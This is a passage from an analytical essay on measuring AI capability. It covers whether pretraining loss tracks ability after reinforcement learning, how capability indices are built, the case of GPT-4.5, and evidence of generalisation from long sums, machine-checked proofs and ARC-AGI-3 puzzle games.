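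Results are more mixed for medical images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialist models that work with both images and text. Specialists often won when the images were of the kind they had trained on. After light training on the task, however, general models frequently matched or beat specialists that had no further training. This fits the elicitation explanation but doesn't prove it, because the general models received labelled examples that those specialists did not.

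AI developers went from specialised to general systems for olympiad mathematics within a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language. Together the systems solved four, enough for a silver medal, and took up to three days on some. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

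Specialised systems had also kept improving. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check, also solved five of the 2025 problems. Google had prepared its general model by giving it a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. The results are strong evidence that a general model doesn't need a specialised design to do this kind of mathematics. But they don't isolate the effect of size, because training methods changed between the two contests and the companies didn't publish the models' sizes.

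### A fair comparison

For a fair comparison, testers should adapt both systems using the same examples and spend about equal effort finding good settings for each. They should also try several ways of adapting the large model, since Qiu and colleagues found that the best method differed from task to task. Equal adaptation can't remove differences in pretraining, so it also helps to write some of the test problems after both systems have finished training.

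*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports adapting every model before the test. Without adaptation, models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The researchers then trained each model on one solved example and used reinforcement learning to train it on the remaining questions without their answers. This brought the two rankings much closer together. Some of the original disagreement presumably came from differences in the models' prior exposure to each test's format. But more consistent rankings don't prove that the models generalise, and this method trains each model on the test questions themselves.

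The comparison should also cover several tasks, because the Sudoku version of TRM would do very well on Sudoku but fail on mazes. As with GPT-3 and BERT, breadth counts in the general model's favour, even if it comes second on every task.

Finally, the testers need a shifted test that is designed to break the shortcuts they suspect and fixed before they see any results. As Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest, they can use about 50 shifted problems to choose between versions of a model, provided they leave those problems out of the final score.

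In an invented example, a school fine-tunes a small specialist model and a large general one on the same 500 shopping problems. It then tests both on 200 new shopping problems and on 200 rainfall problems in which the word "altogether" usually appears when the answer requires subtraction.

| | Shopping problems (home) | Rainfall problems (away) |
|---|---|---|
| Small specialist | 94% | 58% |
| Large general model | 88% | 85% |

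The specialist wins by 6 points on familiar problems and loses by 27 on the rainfall problems. With 200 problems in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points on the familiar problems and 4 on the rainfall problems, so luck could just about explain the win but not the loss. The specialist had probably learned to add when it saw "altogether". The school could check this by writing rainfall problems in which the word goes with addition again. If the specialist's score recovered, the loss would be due to the word rather than the change of topic.

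If the specialist had also won by a wide margin on problems unlike those in the training set, after the school had tried hard to adapt the large model, the school would have good reason to think the large model lacked something the task needs. As things stand, the large model is the better choice for problems that may change. If the school will only set shopping problems like those in the training set, the specialist is at least as good and much cheaper to run.

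## Whether pretraining loss still tracks ability after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without changing its pretraining loss, just as a better harness can raise it without changing the model's parameters. Developers settle a model's size and pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so two models that match on both can end up with very different abilities. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that give outsiders some idea of how large the difference can be.

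### Thirteen losses on private code

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models as a first step towards using them in shared safety standards. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major mathematical results. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so even GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to a choice between fewer than three equally likely tokens. Code is easier to predict than prose because much of it consists of brackets, indentation and names that have already appeared.

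OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own software. Private code is unlikely to be on the web, so this is a cleaner test than most. But nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, and OpenAI admits the amount of code is small, as Mowshowitz points out.

Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch to a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The earlier sentence "The cat sat down" had a total of 8.32 over four tokens, which is a loss of 2.08. If another tokeniser treats "sat down" as one token and the model gives it a probability of 1/8, the total is still 8.32, but the loss over three tokens is 2.77, even though the prediction is just as good. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of notes, warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason.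 If the new tokeniser split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have had a loss of 0.96, and GPT-4o's figure of about 0.90 would be a bigger advance than it appears.

A company could also change the pretraining loss on purpose. If it moves some code from pretraining to a later training stage, the base model's loss on code goes up, but the finished model may be as good as before.

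OpenAI plotted the losses against release dates, which is the biggest limitation for judging scale. Loss can fall because a model has more parameters, more text, better text or a better training method, and the chart doesn't separate these. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

### How an index turns benchmarks into one number

Testing whether loss tracks ability requires a separate measure of ability, usually a capability index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known one, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

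The index uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. In its common form, it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 127 would score 21%, one at 137 would score 43%, and one at 149 would score 71%.

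A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together, so a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Two models can get scores that can be compared even if they share no tests, provided that other models' results link those tests.

According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

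### Equal losses, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so he thinks it misses much of what makes finished models capable.

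His main evidence is a set of models with nearly equal losses. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
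| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so we can't compare a Claude model's loss with a GPT model's.

Other sources give similar scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Epoch AI's public index gives 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3. The upper end of its 90% confidence interval for o3 is 148.51, just below Kaplan's 149. A gap would be expected if Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the index, as oaoage reports, but another news report says the scores came from Epoch's. Both versions rank the models in the same order.

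OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Their losses suggest that they started from GPT-4o's base model or one about as good at predicting code. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, so the gap is about 19 months of progress. The three Sonnets also differ by ten points at nearly equal loss.

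Ranking the four OpenAI models by pretraining loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. If we know a model's loss, we sometimes don't need its size to predict its ability, but we still need to know about its later training.

Reinforcement learning can add so much because it can teach a model to do regularly what it used to do occasionally. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 20. Among 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%, so training will nearly always have a success to reward. If another base model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and training will usually have nothing to reward. A lower pretraining loss can make the first successes more common. Loss indicates potential in this sense, and differences in reinforcement learning would explain why two models with the same potential can perform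 so differently.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of size

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of whether size alone was enough. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's parameter count.

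Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, reports that the GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress. By that measure GPT-4.5 was a success, with a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. That is more than a year's progress at the average rate for 2022 to 2025, though it would reduce the compressed size of a 1,000-token file only from 163 bytes to 158. GPT-4.5 would also give the whole file a probability about a trillion times higher than GPT-4o would.

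GPT-4.5 also scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the index, without the reasoning training that o1 had. Epoch AI found that the best models without such training improved by six points a year, so ten points is a substantial gain.

But the reasoning models, which were presumably smaller than GPT-4.5, gained more from a worse starting point. According to Epoch AI, the full version of o1, released in December 2024, led the index for a little over three months, until the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 came out during that time and so never held the lead. In April, OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, a wider margin than o1's.

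Reasoning models can make up for being smaller by doing more computation for each answer. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley reported that extra computation per answer could make a model outperform one 14 times larger. This held for problems the smaller model could already solve some of the time, as we would expect if reasoning mostly uses ability gained in pretraining.

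So was GPT-4.5 a failure of scale? The results fit into a small table, and the most informative cell is empty.

| | Ordinary post-training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o, 127 | o3, 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5, 137 | No directly comparable model |

If the two gains added up, GPT-4.5 with o3's training would score 159. The result would be higher if reasoning training works better on a stronger base model, and lower if the two kinds of training improve the same answers. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz, but it came much later and used newer training methods, so its score can't show how GPT-4.5 would do with o3's training.

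GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence against the claim that the largest model will be the most capable, though it is no evidence that its extra size was wasted. The ten-point difference is only a rough estimate of what size contributed, because OpenAI may also have changed the training text and post-training.

### The sharp fall of 2026

Loss began to matter more again in 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found a break in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple could be anywhere from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

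The old rate wasn't steady, though. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A straight line through those years averages one large drop with a long period of little change. It matters a lot whether we treat that period as OpenAI's normal pace or as an interruption.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that it was an interruption. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its researchers kept finding improvements that they couldn't yet use in a large model. The company then solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had plenty of spare computing power for several larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar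 terms, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2, enough for another very large training run. The post doesn't present this as certain, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they might be improving faster at predicting code than at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the shape but accepts that it could.

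Anthropic's loss curve helps a little in choosing between these explanations. In an update reported by Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, since a company that never stalled has nothing to catch up on. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Something that affects both companies, such as more computing power or AI help with research, may explain Anthropic's speed-up.

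We can't tell from any of these explanations how much of the fall came from size, because a company that catches up on two years of research improves its methods and data while also making its models larger.

### Why the indices show no matching break

If lower loss means greater ability, ability should have risen faster from early 2026, but it apparently didn't. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break at that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models, which use the MCI.

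Epoch AI found that progress on its index nearly doubled in speed during 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then, and it improved faster at another time, when progress on the index did not speed up.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens to work towards an answer. Pretraining loss measures only the first ability. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so both abilities affect the scores. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of output tokens until 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, its scores could rise steadily throughout.

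| Points gained on the index | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From lower loss | 2 | 10 |
| From better use of output tokens | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

There is good reason to think that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting text. When developers measure loss, the model always continues from the real text and never from its own earlier output, so it never has to notice and correct its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 37% of problems that take 100 steps. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, it will solve 61%, but its loss on other people's finished code may not change at all.

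The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The hypothesis also requires that gains from output tokens slowed just as gains from prediction sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from the first to the second, but otherwise it would be a coincidence. Testers could check the hypothesis by making models answer benchmark questions without reasoning first. If it is right, those scores should have started to rise faster in early 2026.

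The timing of reasoning training might also explain why different companies sped up at different times. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger who had been disappointed by GPT-3 broke the index down by company. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's view that most of Anthropic's speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The blogger asks why it shouldn't be the same jump that OpenAI had made a year earlier, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If so, one method would account for a doubling at each company. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and the blogger calls the data sparse and noisy.

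### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a larger sample. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November 2026, Ivanov studies how much these models improve over time when their base models are equally good at prediction.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the loss of its base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted the result so that tokenisers made no difference. He then fitted a formula of this kind:

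index score = constant − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date in years)

The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models have base models with the same pretraining loss and one comes out a year later, we should expect the later one to score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

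OpenAI's models allow a crude check on whether closed models behave the same way. Epoch AI scores o1, from December 2024, at 142.67 and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 152.03. If their losses were about equal, as Mowshowitz's reading of the chart implies, OpenAI gained about 9 points in a year without better pretraining. That is roughly two thirds of the 14 points a year that the best models gained, and within Ivanov's range. The check uses only two models, and the interval for GPT-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 157.

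Ivanov also tested Ord's worry about code. He measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, using three datasets for each. The three sets of losses were closely correlated, and his estimate changed little whichever set he used. But losses on single datasets weren't always so closely correlated, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's small private sample is reliable.

In this study, loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores, although the largest model has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Adding size to the formula could explain at most the remaining 10%, so among these models size adds little information once we know the loss and the date. The formula has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 19 models, so it will tend to fit them somewhat better than it would fit new ones.

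The date stands in for everything apart from the loss that changed over 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and any training that prepared models for the benchmarks in the index. Later models also tend to have lower losses, which makes the effects of date and loss harder to separate. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed models, especially if a limit on loss made companies put all their effort into later training.

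### A high index score is not generalisation

Chollet's objection to tests made of known tasks also applies to the index, which all these comparisons use as the measure of ability. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and benchmarks tend to use such tasks for the same reason. Part of o3's lead over GPT-4o might therefore come from practice on similar problems.

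A single score can also hide failures. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, nine with ordinary shopping problems and one in which the word "altogether" usually appears in subtraction problems. After further training, a model improves from 70% to 90% on the nine and drops from 60% to 20% on the tenth. Its average rises from 69% to 83%, although it has become much worse at the one unfamiliar test. Item response theory is more complex than averaging, but it also reduces each model's results to one number.

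Equal steps on the index also may not mean equal increases in ability, because the size of a step depends on the formula and the choice of benchmarks. IQ has the same problem, since going from 85 to 100 may not add as much intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This weakens the puzzle about 2026, because if the index is too compressed at the top, a jump in ability might look like steady progress.

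*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the index with work inside AI companies. Forecasters have used ECI scores to estimate the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Naam found that these estimates were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap must come from converting an index score into hours, and real work is messier than a benchmark in ways that have little to do with novelty, such as unclear instructions. Still, a gap this large should make us careful about using an index to judge ability at real work.

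Loss has no ceiling that strong models can reach, and Lorica observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A test on private code is also hard to train for. But OpenAI's code resembles the public code that its models train on, so a low loss on it still reflects success on familiar material. To learn whether the 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o reflects better generalisation, testers would have to give both models problems unlike those in either stage of their training.

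## What success on new problems shows

The surest way to tell whether a model has learned a general method or only practised particular problems is to give it problems whose answers cannot have been in its training text. Long sums are the simplest example. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ ways to choose two 15-digit numbers, so people have written down only a tiny fraction of these sums.

### Fifteen-digit sums

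During the debate over GPT-3 in 2020, one participant predicted how well later models would add under two views of scale. On the weak view, more data and computation help a model fill in the gaps between increasingly rare examples. GPT-4 would then nearly always carry the 1 in three-digit sums and start to do well with five digits, but would still make mistakes when a carry ran across several places. On the strong view, a model eventually learns a rule that works for numbers of any length, because that is the best way to predict sums. GPT-5, if not GPT-4, would then add 15-digit numbers even if its developers had removed every sum of ten or more digits from its training text. The participant thought the weak view more likely for many kinds of task.

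GPT-3 gave the strong view little support, since its 80% accuracy on three-digit additions fell to about 9% with five digits.

*It Ain't That Bad* (2024) trained tiny transformers from scratch, because researchers can't remove the long sums from a finished model's training text. The addition model had roughly 85,000 parameters and was trained on 10,000 three-digit sums, with the answers written backwards so that the units came first. It got almost every new three-digit sum right but every longer sum wrong.

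The model consistently ignored all digits beyond the last three, so it treated 1349 + 2705 as 349 + 705 and answered 1054. In training, the higher places had always held zeros, so a rule that ignored them fitted the data as well as addition did. More three-digit sums would not have helped, because both rules give the same answers to them. The word "altogether" led to the same kind of mistake in the shopping problems.

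Larger models made the same mistakes, at least up to the largest size the researchers could train, and *It Ain't That Bad* cites a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues in which bigger models were no better at longer problems. Changing the design helped much more. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish and colleagues (2024) labelled each digit with its place in the number. Small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

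Today's reasoning models can add 15-digit numbers by writing out the addition column by column, and a model with a code tool can calculate the sum by running code. So the strong view was right about what later models would be able to do, but it's much less clear that it was right about why they can do it.

When two numbers are added column by column, each column has one of ten digits on top, one of ten below, and either a carry or none, which makes 200 possible columns. A model trained on ordinary arithmetic has seen all of them, so when it works through a 15-digit addition this way, only the length is new. With a code tool, it only has to recognise that the task is addition and copy the numbers correctly.

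The 2020 prediction was about what a network learns from predicting text, and a correct answer from Python is no evidence about that. It seems fair to count the answer if we want to know whether the whole system can add, just as we would say that a child who needs paper can add.

Testing the prediction also requires removing the long sums from the training data, which no leading developer is known to have tried. A developer would have to decide whether to remove the explanations of carrying too, then pay for a full training run.

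### A proof that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics have no known solutions to remove from the training data. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude on 20 November 2026.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, it limits the error of a standard formula for counting primes. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263. Under the hypothesis, the error at that point can't exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit, a little above the square root of the number, holds however far one counts. Computers had confirmed many individual cases, but a proof has to cover all of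 them.

Claude's training text must have contained the hypothesis many times, along with its consequences and a lot of number theory that a proof could use, but it can't have contained a proof, because none existed. This rules out the kind of contamination that makes benchmark scores hard to interpret.

Alpöge contributed substantially to the work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician who can tell a promising approach from a hopeless one supplies judgement that is hard to learn from any amount of text. We can't tell from a single joint success whether Claude would have found the approach alone.

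The first version of the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. A second version, posted five days after the first, had 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein's checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that one too. The second version is more than 200 times shorter, so most of the first was unnecessary. The extra length may be a sign of a long search with many detours, though computer-written code can also be bulky for more ordinary reasons.

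A checker like Lean also makes search much more productive. Suppose a model proves a difficult lemma in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts it has a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, somebody would have to read thousands of wrong proofs to find the right one. The model still has to write the valid proof, because a checker can only reject bad ones, and a program that produced random text would not find one in any realistic number of attempts. But the final success rate depends on the checker and the number of attempts as well as the model.

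Lean's check also doesn't measure how unfamiliar the reasoning was. A proof can pass whether it combines known techniques in a new order or depends on an idea that nobody has had before. Combining known techniques is already generalisation in the compositional sense, and it is what most mathematicians do most of the time.

Other famous problems were solved in the same year. Faisal mentions an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force. In July OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any one line leaves the network as connected as before. It is that in every such network, one can choose closed loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces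 are such loops, because each edge borders two faces.

These proofs show that AI systems can solve problems whose solutions were not in their training text. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because companies announce the problems their models solve and outsiders rarely learn how many others the models attempted. A test with a fixed set of problems gives a success rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly on one such test in the same month.

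### Games without instructions

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has to work out both the controls and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although ordinary members of the public had collectively solved every game. Either the model's success on other new problems did not carry over to these games, or the test failed to bring out its ability. OpenAI tripled the score by changing the settings, which suggests that the low score was largely due to how the model was tested.

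Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly since the test launched in March 2026. In the months after the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In late July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder reports that it solved five games no model had solved before, and that it translated some of the puzzles into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. By September, GPT-6 scored close to 100%.

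| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |

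Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have almost equal scores on the first two versions of ARC but are nearly 70 points apart on the third. Testing both models on unfamiliar grid puzzles would not have revealed this gap. Part of it may come from the harness, which changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account of how a model plays these games. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, though it did better with none than with a little. With OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting and 99.9% at best.

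Astra's notes show something of its method. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and its planned moves in order. When it had a code tool, it also wrote programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote one to find routes, then one for combat once it met the guards, then one to predict where patrols would go, and it compared the predictions with what it saw. This looks much more like working out a new system of rules than recalling an old one. Astra may well have trained on similar games, but it could not have known from them how this maze's patrols moved.

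ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra at maximum effort, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

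People are still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for every game they finished, or between $13 and $18 a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be $171 a game even if it had covered all 110 hidden games. The two figures measure different things, though, because most of the human fee paid people to turn up. A model's thinking between moves also doesn't count as an action, so Astra can use more computation to take fewer actions.

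The result is strong evidence of generalisation in games of this kind. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress but points out that the games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order

Models can fail at combining familiar parts in controlled experiments and still solve open problems. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) attribute little of this success to the network. They argue that even the best transformers are still poor at compositional generalisation, and that developers compensate by brute force, training them on ever more kinds of task and ever longer ones. In their view, a good harness offers another way, because it can divide an unfamiliar problem into pieces so that each call to the model is in distribution.

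Writing out a long sum does the same thing on a small scale, since it turns one new problem into 15 old ones.

Zhang and Khattab studied recursive language models. The harness stores a long input, and the model writes code that splits it up, sends the pieces to further calls of the model and combines the results, so the model doesn't read the input all at once. For example, to count the complaints about late delivery in 10,000 customer reviews, the model can write a program that makes 100 calls, each counting the complaints in 100 reviews, and adds up the counts. With 320,000 reviews, the program makes 3,200 calls, but no call is any harder. Adding up the rainfall in thousands of weather reports has the same structure, so the program hardly has to change.

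They trained such models and found that one trained on short tasks could handle tasks 8 to 32 times as long, and that a strategy learned on one task carried over to others with the same structure. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer between tasks with Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters. Transfer between tasks therefore does not require a very large model.

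Hurley also tested whether the same effect could do harm. A model trained to add up the results of its calls might keep adding when a new task needs the largest result. In the tests, the trained model never combined results the wrong way more often than the untrained model did. One accuracy score seemed to show harm, but the size of the apparent harm varied with the random seed. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than a fixed habit of adding.

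A harness can't remove all the novelty from a problem. A programmer or a model still has to see that the reviews can be counted in batches, and many problems can't be divided so neatly. If a programmer designs the split, the programmer has done the generalising. In a recursive language model, the model writes the program, so it does some of the generalising, and choosing a good split for a new kind of problem may be the kind of composition that Zhang and Khattab think transformers are weak at. Finding a way to divide the problem was presumably most of the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis.

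Theoretical work gives partial support to their view of transformers. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which relies mainly on pattern matching can swap one fragment for another only if it has seen both produce the same results in the same contexts. Suppose Ann's mother is also Bob's sister, and the training text gives the same home city and the same school under both descriptions. A model that has also read who employs Ann's mother can then work out who employs Bob's sister. If the text never puts the two phrases in matching contexts, the model has no basis for the swap, even if it has read elsewhere that both are called Carla. The principle applies to models to the extent that they match patterns, so it can't show that large models do nothing else.

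Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more hopeful in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained standard networks on families of tasks built from shared parts, and found that simply increasing the data and model size led to compositional generalisation, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. They too note that the most capable models still fail often enough to raise doubts.

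The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both, success depends on what the training data cover. Redhardt and colleagues also attribute part of this success to size, but their result is for increasing data and size together. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a larger model trained on the same narrow data would combine things in new ways.

### Answers that can be checked

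Besides being new, the proofs and puzzle games have answers that a computer can check at once. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI a transformative technology, and they expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

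The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, made a similar forecast in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He calls Astra impressive and sees its symbolic notes as vindicating his long-held view that AI needs explicit models of the world. But he expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He sees the main unknown as how robust the ability is.

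A checker can supply rewards during reinforcement learning and sort good attempts from bad ones after training. It can't do either for a plan to reorganise a hospital, because the results take years to arrive and the staff may still disagree about whether the plan worked.

The progress of 2026 was concentrated in areas where answers can be checked. We would hardly expect this if the progress came only from larger models predicting text better, because the web has far more advice, argument and planning than formal proof. The concentration suggests that reinforcement learning and search were major causes. It may also be partly an artefact of measurement, because progress is easier to see in mathematics than in hospital management, where a much better plan may look no different on paper from a mediocre one.

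I would not put too much weight on this comparison, because nobody has a good common scale for the two kinds of task. But it does limit what we can infer from the proofs. Success on a new theorem is good evidence that a system will prove other new theorems, but much weaker evidence that it will solve new problems whose answers nobody can check.

### Would size have told us?

The evidence that AI systems now solve new problems is much stronger than the evidence that we could have known this from their size.

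Frieder entered the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system built on an open model of 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. To fit the model on the card, Frieder removed some of its parameters and stored many of the rest in three bits each. While playing, the system saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files, which it read again later. GPT-3 could not have played, because one picture from a game has 4,096 cells and GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Judged by parameter count alone, the two systems would rank about equal, although the counts are not strictly comparable because the newer model uses only part of its network for each token.

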